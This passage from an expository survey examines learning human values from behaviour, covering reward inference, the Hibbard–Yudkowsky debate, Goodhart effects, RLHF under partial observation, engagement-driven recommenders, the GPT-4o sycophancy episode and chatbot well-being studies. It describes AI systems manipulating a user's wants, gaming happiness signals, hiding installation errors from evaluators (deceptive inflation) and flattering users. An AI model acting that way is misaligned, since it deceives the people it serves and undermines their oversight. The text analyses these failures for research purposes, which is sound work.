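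The papers also make incompatible assumptions about which reward functions are possible. Priya's behaviour is the same whether the loans on offer are small or enormous, so a range of reward functions fits it equally well. Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude such a plateau. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one reward function that fits best, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions don't hold could get catastrophically bad estimates without knowing it.

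A designer could remove the plateaus by restricting the learner to certain reward functions, such as those without huge gains and losses that happen to cancel. This restriction would be reasonable for most people's route home. But Skalse and Abate point out that it helps only if the true reward function is among those allowed, and the choice of which to allow is another normative assumption.

The experimental evidence lies between the two positions. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite a study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that tested many models of human bias. The study found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more accurate could reduce them. So improving the models seems worthwhile, but a designer can't assume that a nearly correct model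 will produce a nearly correct estimate.

### Systems that stay uncertain and keep asking

A system could avoid committing to a single estimate of what a person values, since any estimate may be wrong. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed treating the person and the machine as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game. Both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does and says. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

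Suppose Marek's assistant assigns a 60 percent probability to a cigarette being worth 1 to him and a 40 percent probability to it being worth −1. Buying him one has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking him first annoys him slightly, which subtracts 0.02, and the assistant estimates a 90 percent chance that his answer will be right. If it asks, and buys only if he says he likes smoking, the expected value is 0.54 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.48. This is higher than the value of buying without asking, so the assistant asks.

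Suppose that Marek loves smoking and has no wish to stop, but is embarrassed about it and tells everyone that he wants to quit. After his first answer, the assistant's probability that he likes smoking falls from 60 to 14 percent. Asking again is still worthwhile, and after the second answer the probability is below 2 percent. A third question isn't worth the annoyance, because even if Marek then said that he liked smoking, the assistant wouldn't make the purchase. It therefore stops asking, almost certain that he doesn't like smoking when in fact he does.

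The assistant's list included the true reward function, but not the possibility that Marek says one thing and wants another. Staying uncertain therefore helps only if the system considers the right combination of reward function and planner, including how the person answers questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related warning from Smitha Milli and colleagues that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

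The designer could add the embarrassed Marek to the list. If he would say he wants to quit regardless of what he really wants, the assistant can't learn what he wants from his answers and has to use other evidence. If the designer added every possible planner, no answer could rule out a reward function, because answering a question is also an action. The list has to include Marek's true planner but be short enough that the evidence can rule out some reward functions, and the designer can't learn from observation where to stop adding planners.

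Uncertainty can also make a system behave worse. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that best serves people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot would take control away from that person. They also show that a machine may gain by changing what people want.

Suppose Marek's life is worth 50 to him if the assistant leaves him alone. The assistant could manipulate him into craving something easy to supply, such as the hum of a refrigerator. His life would then be worth 49.8 by his original wants and 100 by his new ones. If the assistant thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that the new wants are the ones that count, manipulating him has an expected value of 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 50.3, which is more than 50, so it manipulates him. Asking him afterwards would not reveal the problem, because he would say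 that he loves the hum. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture the idea of self-determination. To rule the manipulation out, a designer would have to specify that wants created by the assistant don't count, and explain how those differ from the wants people acquire through advice or education.

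## Rewarding a machine for the signs of happiness

An assistant that gives Marek a craving for the hum of a refrigerator scores well because it has changed what he wants. A designer could try to avoid this by ignoring his wants and rewarding the machine whenever he seems happy. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) made an early proposal of this kind, and people were still arguing about it two decades later.

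### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted instead to control what the machine was rewarded for.

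Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would get positive rewards when people were happy and negative rewards when they weren't. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness so that they could plan for it.

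Hibbard warned against reducing the reward to a single number such as average happiness. If three people's happiness is 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, the average is about 5.7, and it rises to 7.5 if the third person dies. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed.

### Drugs and mannequins

In 2003 Hibbard published *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a critique of the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in an email that May that a machine built to Hibbard's own design could satisfy its goal with a drug, which he called euphoride, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would seem to work until the machine was strong enough to replace people with mannequins without being stopped.

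People on the drug might feel wonderful, so that outcome is bad only if something besides felt happiness matters. Mannequins feel and want nothing, so a world full of them would contain the signs of happiness but no happiness in any sense.

Hibbard replied the next day that only a crude stimulus-response system would behave like this. An intelligent machine would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and in that model happiness would be associated with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies start by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into a rich love for their mothers. Hibbard said he lived for the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

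The baby example shows that, at least in humans, values learned from simple signs can come to concern the person showing those signs. The same may not happen in a machine, which may lack whatever else in a baby's brain makes it happen. A better model of the world doesn't help by itself, because it also makes the machine better at predicting how many smiles it could get from mannequins.

Hibbard also pointed out that the objection would apply to any definition of values in terms of things a machine can detect. He meant this as a reason to reject the objection, but if the objection is sound, it gives us reason to worry about all such definitions.

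The drug came up again in 2006, when Robin Lee Powell, a member of the same mailing list, suggested that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction, which most people wouldn't see in someone whose pleasure centres were always on. Powell said he would never do this to anyone because he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would act only on what made them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

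His proposal was now to reward the machine for signs of life satisfaction, including self-reports, rather than signs of felt happiness. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the drug, but not to the one about the mannequins, since a powerful machine could also stage the signs of a satisfied life.

### Tiny smiley faces

In a draft book chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard protested by email on 5 June 2006 that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

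Yudkowsky answered on 6 June that nobody asks the machine to check whether its program is right. The program determines the machine's aim, and the machine uses its intelligence to achieve that aim. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers carry little weight compared with a galaxy full of what it counts as smiles.

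In a longer email on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as someone wants. Suppose the training pictures include three smiles, marked as positive, and some dogs, cats and boats, marked as negative, but no molecular smiley face. One rule counts the smiley face as a smile and another doesn't, but both fit every training picture. The machine can easily tell the smiley face from a human smile, but it can also tell two human smiles apart, so detecting a difference doesn't determine whether it matters for the classification.

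Yudkowsky was right on this point, and the contradiction that Hibbard complained of isn't there. As Yudkowsky's defenders later said, the machine may know what people meant and not care. Similarly, a call-centre manager whose bonus depends on customer ratings can tell a satisfied customer from one who gave five stars in return for a voucher, but she may still hand out vouchers.

But the argument shows only that the bad rule fits the training pictures. Which rule a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to expect smiley faces in particular. His main illustration, which he later admitted might not be true, was a story about an army neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard could also have removed this mistake by adding smiley faces to the negative examples, although he would still have had to anticipate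 other mistakes.

### Rewarding agreement with people

Hibbard's better reply was that he had already changed the design. In 2004 he had proposed that machines keep relearning what happiness looks like and be rewarded for agreeing with people about it. In an email of 7 June 2006, he disowned the permanent recogniser and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. In that version, the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as people do, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it would have no reason to kill miserable people.

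Hibbard added on 15 June that people constantly rely on agreeing about which things a word applies to. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this too.

The revised design would probably deal with the smiley faces. However, it measures agreement by its outward signs, and Yudkowsky's counterpart to the smiley faces was tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". The design also relies on the people it currently recognises to correct its idea of who counts as a person, so if that idea went wrong, the wrong judges would be correcting it.

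Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* explains why people may disagree in just the cases where their agreement is needed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine how to classify a modern patient who is still breathing although much of her brain is gone. Doctors and relatives have to settle such a case by moral argument, which played no part in labelling the Greek pictures. New technology keeps producing such cases, and a powerful machine would produce many more. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about some cases and claimed only that the machine would follow their judgement where they agree.

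The essay ends with an objection that would apply even if the machine had a perfect concept of a smile. At first the machine could get smiles only by pleasing people. Later it could wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them. Hibbard always meant to use more than smiles, but the same objection applies to any fixed list of signs.

### What later critics add in Hibbard's favour

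Critics have pointed out that later results weakened parts of the essay. It mocks the idea that a neural network could learn to play chess from examples of winning and losing games. DeepMind later trained a network on expert games of Go and improved it by having it play itself. Without looking ahead, the network won 85 percent of its games against a strong conventional program. Neural networks have also learned fuzzy human concepts from examples much better than most people expected in 2008.

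This matters because the essay treats the problem as one of communication, where the hard part is conveying what a word like "good" does and doesn't cover. If examples can convey this fairly well, Hibbard's first step is more feasible than the essay allows.

The critics also note that Hibbard didn't expect machines to start caring about people merely because they understood them. He wanted to install the recogniser as the machine's values before the machine became powerful. So objecting that a machine may know but not care doesn't fully answer him. An objector also has to show that the recogniser wouldn't be good enough when engineers installed it, or that they wouldn't know how to make the machine aim at what it recognised.

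Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a recogniser trained on people's labels may learn what *looks* happy to the labellers, including their mistakes, such as taking the smiles of the airline passengers whose bags had gone missing for happiness. They add that even if the recogniser is accurate on ordinary faces, a machine that maximises the recogniser's score will search for the most extreme case it can find.

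### How selection widens the gap

Some invented numbers show how much harm that search can do. Suppose a hotel lets a program choose among many ways of greeting a guest, using a camera to score the guest's smile. Let H be how happy a greeting makes the guest, compared with the average greeting, and let E be the camera's error. The sign of happiness is

S = H + E

Suppose H and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program picks a greeting with a sign of 4, a score that only about one greeting in 430 reaches. How happy should the hotel expect the guest to be?

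The answer is 2. H and E have the same distribution, so nothing in the total favours one over the other. Given that they add up to 4, each has an expected value of 2. For errors of a different size, the formula is

E[H | S = s] = s × σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_E²)

where σ_H and σ_E are the standard deviations of happiness and error. A camera with half the error would raise the expected happiness from 2 to 4 × 1 / 1.25 = 3.2.

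The gap between sign and happiness grows as the hotel searches harder. It is 1 for a greeting with a sign of 2, and 2 for a greeting with a sign of 4. But the guest's expected happiness also grows, so with errors like these the hotel still benefits from searching harder, though it gets less happiness than it expects. Noise in the sign alone isn't enough to make optimisation harmful.

The error would have heavier tails if it stayed the same for 99 greetings in 100 but had a standard deviation of 10 for the other one. Perhaps that greeting makes guests pull a face that the camera badly misreads.

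| Sign of the chosen greeting | Expected happiness, normal error | Expected happiness, occasional large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

At modest scores the two cameras are almost equally good. Beyond a sign of about 4.3, the second one gets worse the harder the program searches, because a huge score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a delighted guest. Such scores are also easy to find, since about one greeting in 470 has a sign of 8 or more, compared with one in 130 million when all the errors are small. A hotel that tested the camera on a few dozen ordinary greetings would probably notice nothing wrong.

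So far the errors have been accidents that the program only picked among, but a more capable system can produce them. Suppose it has ten hours of staff time to spend. An hour spent on the guests' comfort raises both their happiness and the sign by 1. An hour spent on the sign alone, say by coaching guests to smile at the camera, raises the sign by 0.5 and leaves their happiness unchanged. The system spends all ten hours on comfort, which raises both happiness and the sign by 10.

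Then someone finds a better way to coach guests, which raises the sign by 3 an hour. The system switches all ten hours to coaching, and the sign rises by 30, but the guests are no happier than if the staff had done nothing. The records from before the switch would show a perfect match between smiles and happiness, however many years they covered. This is Yudkowsky's point about the machine that behaves well while it is weak, and the system's goal does not have to change for this to happen.

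### When the person judging sees only part of what happened

Hibbard's revised design relied on people to judge whether the machine was right, as RLHF does. Those people may not know everything the machine did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in that case.

In their model, a person compares two sequences of events but sees only part of each. From what they see, they form a belief about what happened, which gives them an expected total reward for each sequence. Their choice between the two follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to these expected rewards. The learner wrongly assumes the person saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always look the same, it learns the reward people *think* they are getting, and trains a policy to maximise that.

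For a sequence s, let G(s) be the true total reward and G_obs(s) the total the person expects after seeing their part of it. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one. The policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the person. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse, because it gives up something of value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

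Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't one that RLHF could have picked, then the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. The chosen policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so the chosen policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one.

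### An assistant that hides its errors

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. It first installs some graphics drivers, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 to the value for the user, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the second installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and subtracts 6 instead of 5.

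A log that mentions only the drivers can therefore mean that the assistant stopped there (a total of 1) or that it failed and hid the error (1 − 6 = −5). Suppose the user thinks these equally likely. Such a log then looks worth −2 to them. If the installation succeeds half the time, the options compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
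| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

In the last row, a success totals 11 and a hidden failure −5, for an average of 3. But the user scores the hidden failure as −2, so the average looks like 4.5 to them. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation of 1.5. With these values, the assistant would show its errors only if the user thought that more than five in six such logs concealed a failure.

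More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose that installation succeeds only one time in ten, and that the user is 90 percent sure that a log mentioning only the drivers hides a failure. The best policy is to stop, which is worth 1, but to this user it looks worth −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. Hiding the errors looks slightly worse. So the assistant shows overjustification: it attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

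The gap would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaved and could reason perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call that unrealistic. When they trained simulated assistants, the switch from hiding errors to showing them came exactly where the theory predicted.

### What remains ambiguous when the learner knows what the person saw

An obvious fix is to tell the learner what the person could see and what they would conclude from it. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but can leave an ambiguity that no number of comparisons will remove. Adding amounts to the rewards doesn't change the person's comparisons if, for everything the person might see, those amounts average to zero under the person's beliefs.

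In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of a success across both. The true value is 10 in each case, but values of −10 with errors shown and 30 with errors hidden have the same average, so they would lead to the same choices. A learner that settled on those values would teach the assistant to hide its errors, even though it had modelled the user correctly.

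In simulations, learners that knew the user's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not determine which policy was best. In the fourth case, the assistant kept hiding its errors. In an example with different software, the ambiguity disappears, and small mistakes about the user's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

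All of this assumes Boltzmann rationality, which Lang and colleagues say is false of real people. They call the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They also doubt that anyone forms beliefs about everything a complex system does, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about.

### The evaluator's beliefs as a second hidden state

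An evaluator's choice depends on what they value and on what they think happened, and the learner observes neither. Take two users of the installation assistant:

| | Chance that a drivers-only log hides a failure | Cost of a hidden failure | How such a log looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 50% | 6 | −2 |
| Oskar | 30% | 10 | −2 |

Nadia is more suspicious, and Oskar minds hidden failures more. If they are equally suspicious of a completely empty log, they will choose with the same probabilities in every comparison, and RLHF will give both an assistant that hides errors. When installation succeeds half the time, this leaves Nadia 0.5 worse off than showing the errors would, and Oskar 2.5 worse off. A learner could distinguish them only if it had information about how suspicious each was, and suspicion is a mental state just as annoyance is.

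Beliefs also affect feelings directly. A user who wrongly thinks that everything is fine may be genuinely pleased without having got what they wanted, as Ines was on the lower of her two summits. The mannequins are the opposite case, because the signs of happiness remain but there is nobody left who could be pleased or mistaken.

Developers can narrow the gap for software. Lang and colleagues suggest combining quick judgements based on partial information with some more laborious ones based on the full record, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. The first option works because a full record of an installation exists, whereas no such record exists of how pleased the user was.

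## Systems in use that learn from clicks, ratings and conversations

A video site records what people watch and for how long, but not how much they enjoy it. Companies that run video sites and chatbots use signals like these to decide what to show people and how to train their systems. Whether this harms users depends on how closely the signals match what is good for them in practice.

### Why a longer session need not mean a happier user

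*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two selves share control of a user who looks at one item after another. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and the chance of reaching that point after any given item is 1 − q. For each item viewed, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. They treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

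A session therefore has two phases. While the deliberate self is still interested, the user looks at an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W. After that the deliberate self wants to leave, but it has to wait until an item fails to grip the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

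average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Here are some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
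| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that only measured session length would see almost the same improvement in the second and fourth rows, although one change doubles the value to the user and the other removes nearly all of it. If it kept making its content harder to stop watching, sessions would grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that makes sessions longest leaves the user with no benefit.

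The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so its mistake doesn't come from greed. Gripping content isn't always bad, either. If v rises with p, as in v = 2 + 0.4p, the value to the user climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.93.

The model shows how this could happen, but not that any real platform is in the fourth row. It also assumes that the deliberate self is right, which is a value judgement. A man who says he wastes his evenings on football clips may enjoy them more than anything else he would have done.

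### What a platform loses by counting clicks

Clicks can mislead a platform even if its users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always pick whatever they value most at that moment. Their clicks can still mislead because each one counts the same whether the person is mildly pleased or delighted.

The platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items have a very high value to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value across all users is zero. For instance, one user in a hundred might value them at 99. Because each item's appeal varies randomly, people sometimes pick a kind they usually like less.

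Users shown two popular items pick one 84 percent of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, users who dislike niche items pick something 76 percent of the time. When niche enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by never showing niche items, so it never identifies the enthusiasts.

Besbes and colleagues propose that a platform start by showing each user one item of each kind. The platform switches a user to popular items once their choices make them seem less likely to be an enthusiast than at the start. For most users this takes one screen. In the limit where enthusiasts are very rare, a platform that gives each period 0.99 times the weight of the one before loses 0.12 percent of its engagement under this policy, while users gain 53.4 percent in value. A platform that counts only the current period loses 10.6 percent, and its users gain 29.3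 percent.

The better policy gives people a chance to reveal an unusual taste and then tracks what they choose, without measuring how much they value anything. It requires knowing how common and how strong such tastes are, but Besbes and colleagues also simulated a cruder version that doesn't. This version shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds and then sticks to the kind the user picked more often. When strong niche tastes were rare and the platform was patient, it also gave users much more value with very little loss of engagement.

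The 53 percent is an average, and it comes almost entirely from the enthusiasts. In the example with one enthusiast in a hundred, 99 people get a slightly worse first screen and one gets an enormous benefit every time. Adding these up requires a common scale for different people's happiness, and Bond and Lang doubt that surveys can supply one. The policy also relies on people choosing what is best for them. If users had the impulsive self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, a period of experimentation could identify the content each of them finds hardest to stop watching.

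### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides field evidence from Twitter, now X. Twitter's ranking system at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

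Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though it picked political tweets they said they liked less.

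The ranking departed only modestly from what readers wanted, and only for political tweets, so these results don't support a blanket claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. Readers reported feeling happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the increase in happiness, but they had expected the other three emotions to decrease. Someone who had asked only about happiness would have thought the ranking was doing well.

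The comparison is also limited to one platform in one month, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Chronological order is only one alternative, and Milli and colleagues simulated another by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Even if people answered truthfully, a platform that showed them what they said they wanted might give them a more one-sided picture of politics.

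### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers can collect opinions more directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

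OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if each signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 7. If ratings make up 10 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 5.8 to 5.2. If they make up 30 percent, the flattering one wins by 5.6 to 5.4.

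Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

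The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plausibly contributed to the shift towards sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they were the main cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, published a few days later, OpenAI was more cautious and called its explanation an "early assessment". It said that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, may each have contributed, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, which would have been the obvious way to isolate their effect.

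The case is better evidence about testing than about what made the model sycophantic. Users who tried the model approved of it, and OpenAI launched it because of that approval, which didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI judged the behaviour bad by its own published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, but didn't report how many users were worse off. Someone who thinks a good answer is simply one that users approve of would have little reason to call the update a mistake.

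### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

Developers could also look in the conversations themselves for signs of how people are doing. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried this on more than three million conversations, without any human reading them. They built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to check whether a conversation contains a particular emotional cue, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

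The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey about how people saw ChatGPT, but could match only about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to compare their answers with their chats. Respondents who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect real differences between groups of users. It doesn't show that they can detect whether a particular user is lonely, and considering ChatGPT a friend isn't the same as being happy or unhappy.

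Emotional use was concentrated among a few people. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional use, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore look fine even if these people were doing badly.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a randomised trial run by the same team. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial, using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional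 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, though one averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, after allowing for their starting levels. The link was modest. Time spent with the chatbot correlated at −0.22 with the change in socialising, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation.

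The study didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so the heavy users may have been people whose lives were already getting worse. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

The trial gives a reason to distrust time spent as a measure of well-being. Across the whole trial, the people who talked longest did worse. Yet people given the engaging voice talked for longer than people given text (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4) and, for the same amount of use, were less lonely and less dependent. A developer who compared only those two groups might conclude that longer conversations were a good sign.

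The classifier results partly matched the questionnaire answers. People who said at the start that they were lonely showed more emotional cues in their conversations, as did people who socialised less. But Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for people who began with greater dependence on the chatbot or more problematic use, which are the conditions a developer would most want to detect.

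Two features of the classifiers suggest that developers should be careful about using them as a target. First, the trial counted a conversation as containing a cue if any message in it did, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of messages, it would flag about 10 percent of conversations with ten messages and 39 percent of those with fifty, even if none contained the cue. Phang and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis to adjust for length. Second, many of the classifiers also look at what the chatbot writes. The engaging voice triggered these classifiers more often than the neutral voice, but the users' messages showed no matching increase. A company that measured emotional warmth in conversations could therefore raise its score by making the chatbot more effusive.

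The questionnaires have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and 28 days may be too short for lasting changes to appear. The survey of ordinary users covered only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Proposals to optimise chatbots for well-being

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

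In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, returning is a better sign than a long session, because the deliberate self decides whether to come back. But that self returns whenever it expects any benefit. The users in the table who got values of 20 and 1 would both return, so a company that counted returns would notice a problem only when people quit. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described parental controls and a planned feature for naming a trusted contact. These may protect people in trouble, but they don't measure whether a typical user is better off.

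Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that developers should offer at least one chatbot mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer, and a rater comparing single replies might well prefer it. Repeated over several weeks, though, the same answer could help the user avoid facing the truth, and ratings of single replies would not capture that harm.

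Anderson and colleagues propose three ways to measure it, which differ mainly in price:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view.
- A more expensive option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive is to follow up with users days or weeks later and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

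Follow-ups could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues would use these questionnaires first to evaluate chatbots, and would use them for training only after researchers had validated them.

Methods that rely on features or predictions still need follow-ups with users to check that those features and predictions go with good outcomes. The follow-ups are self-reports, so people may misremember, use the rating scale differently or not respond. A chatbot trained to reduce regret could do so by giving better advice or by persuading people that their bad decisions were good ones. Randomly assigning users to different chatbots would help to show whether the advice made a difference, but not whether regret fell because of better decisions or because of persuasion.

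Critics could say that such measurements are too noisy and intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but reply that companies already train on engagement and similar signs, and that this can shape people's lives over the long run without anyone checking the results. This is a good reason to collect follow-ups but a weaker reason to optimise them, since optimising a poor measure of well-being can also do damage.

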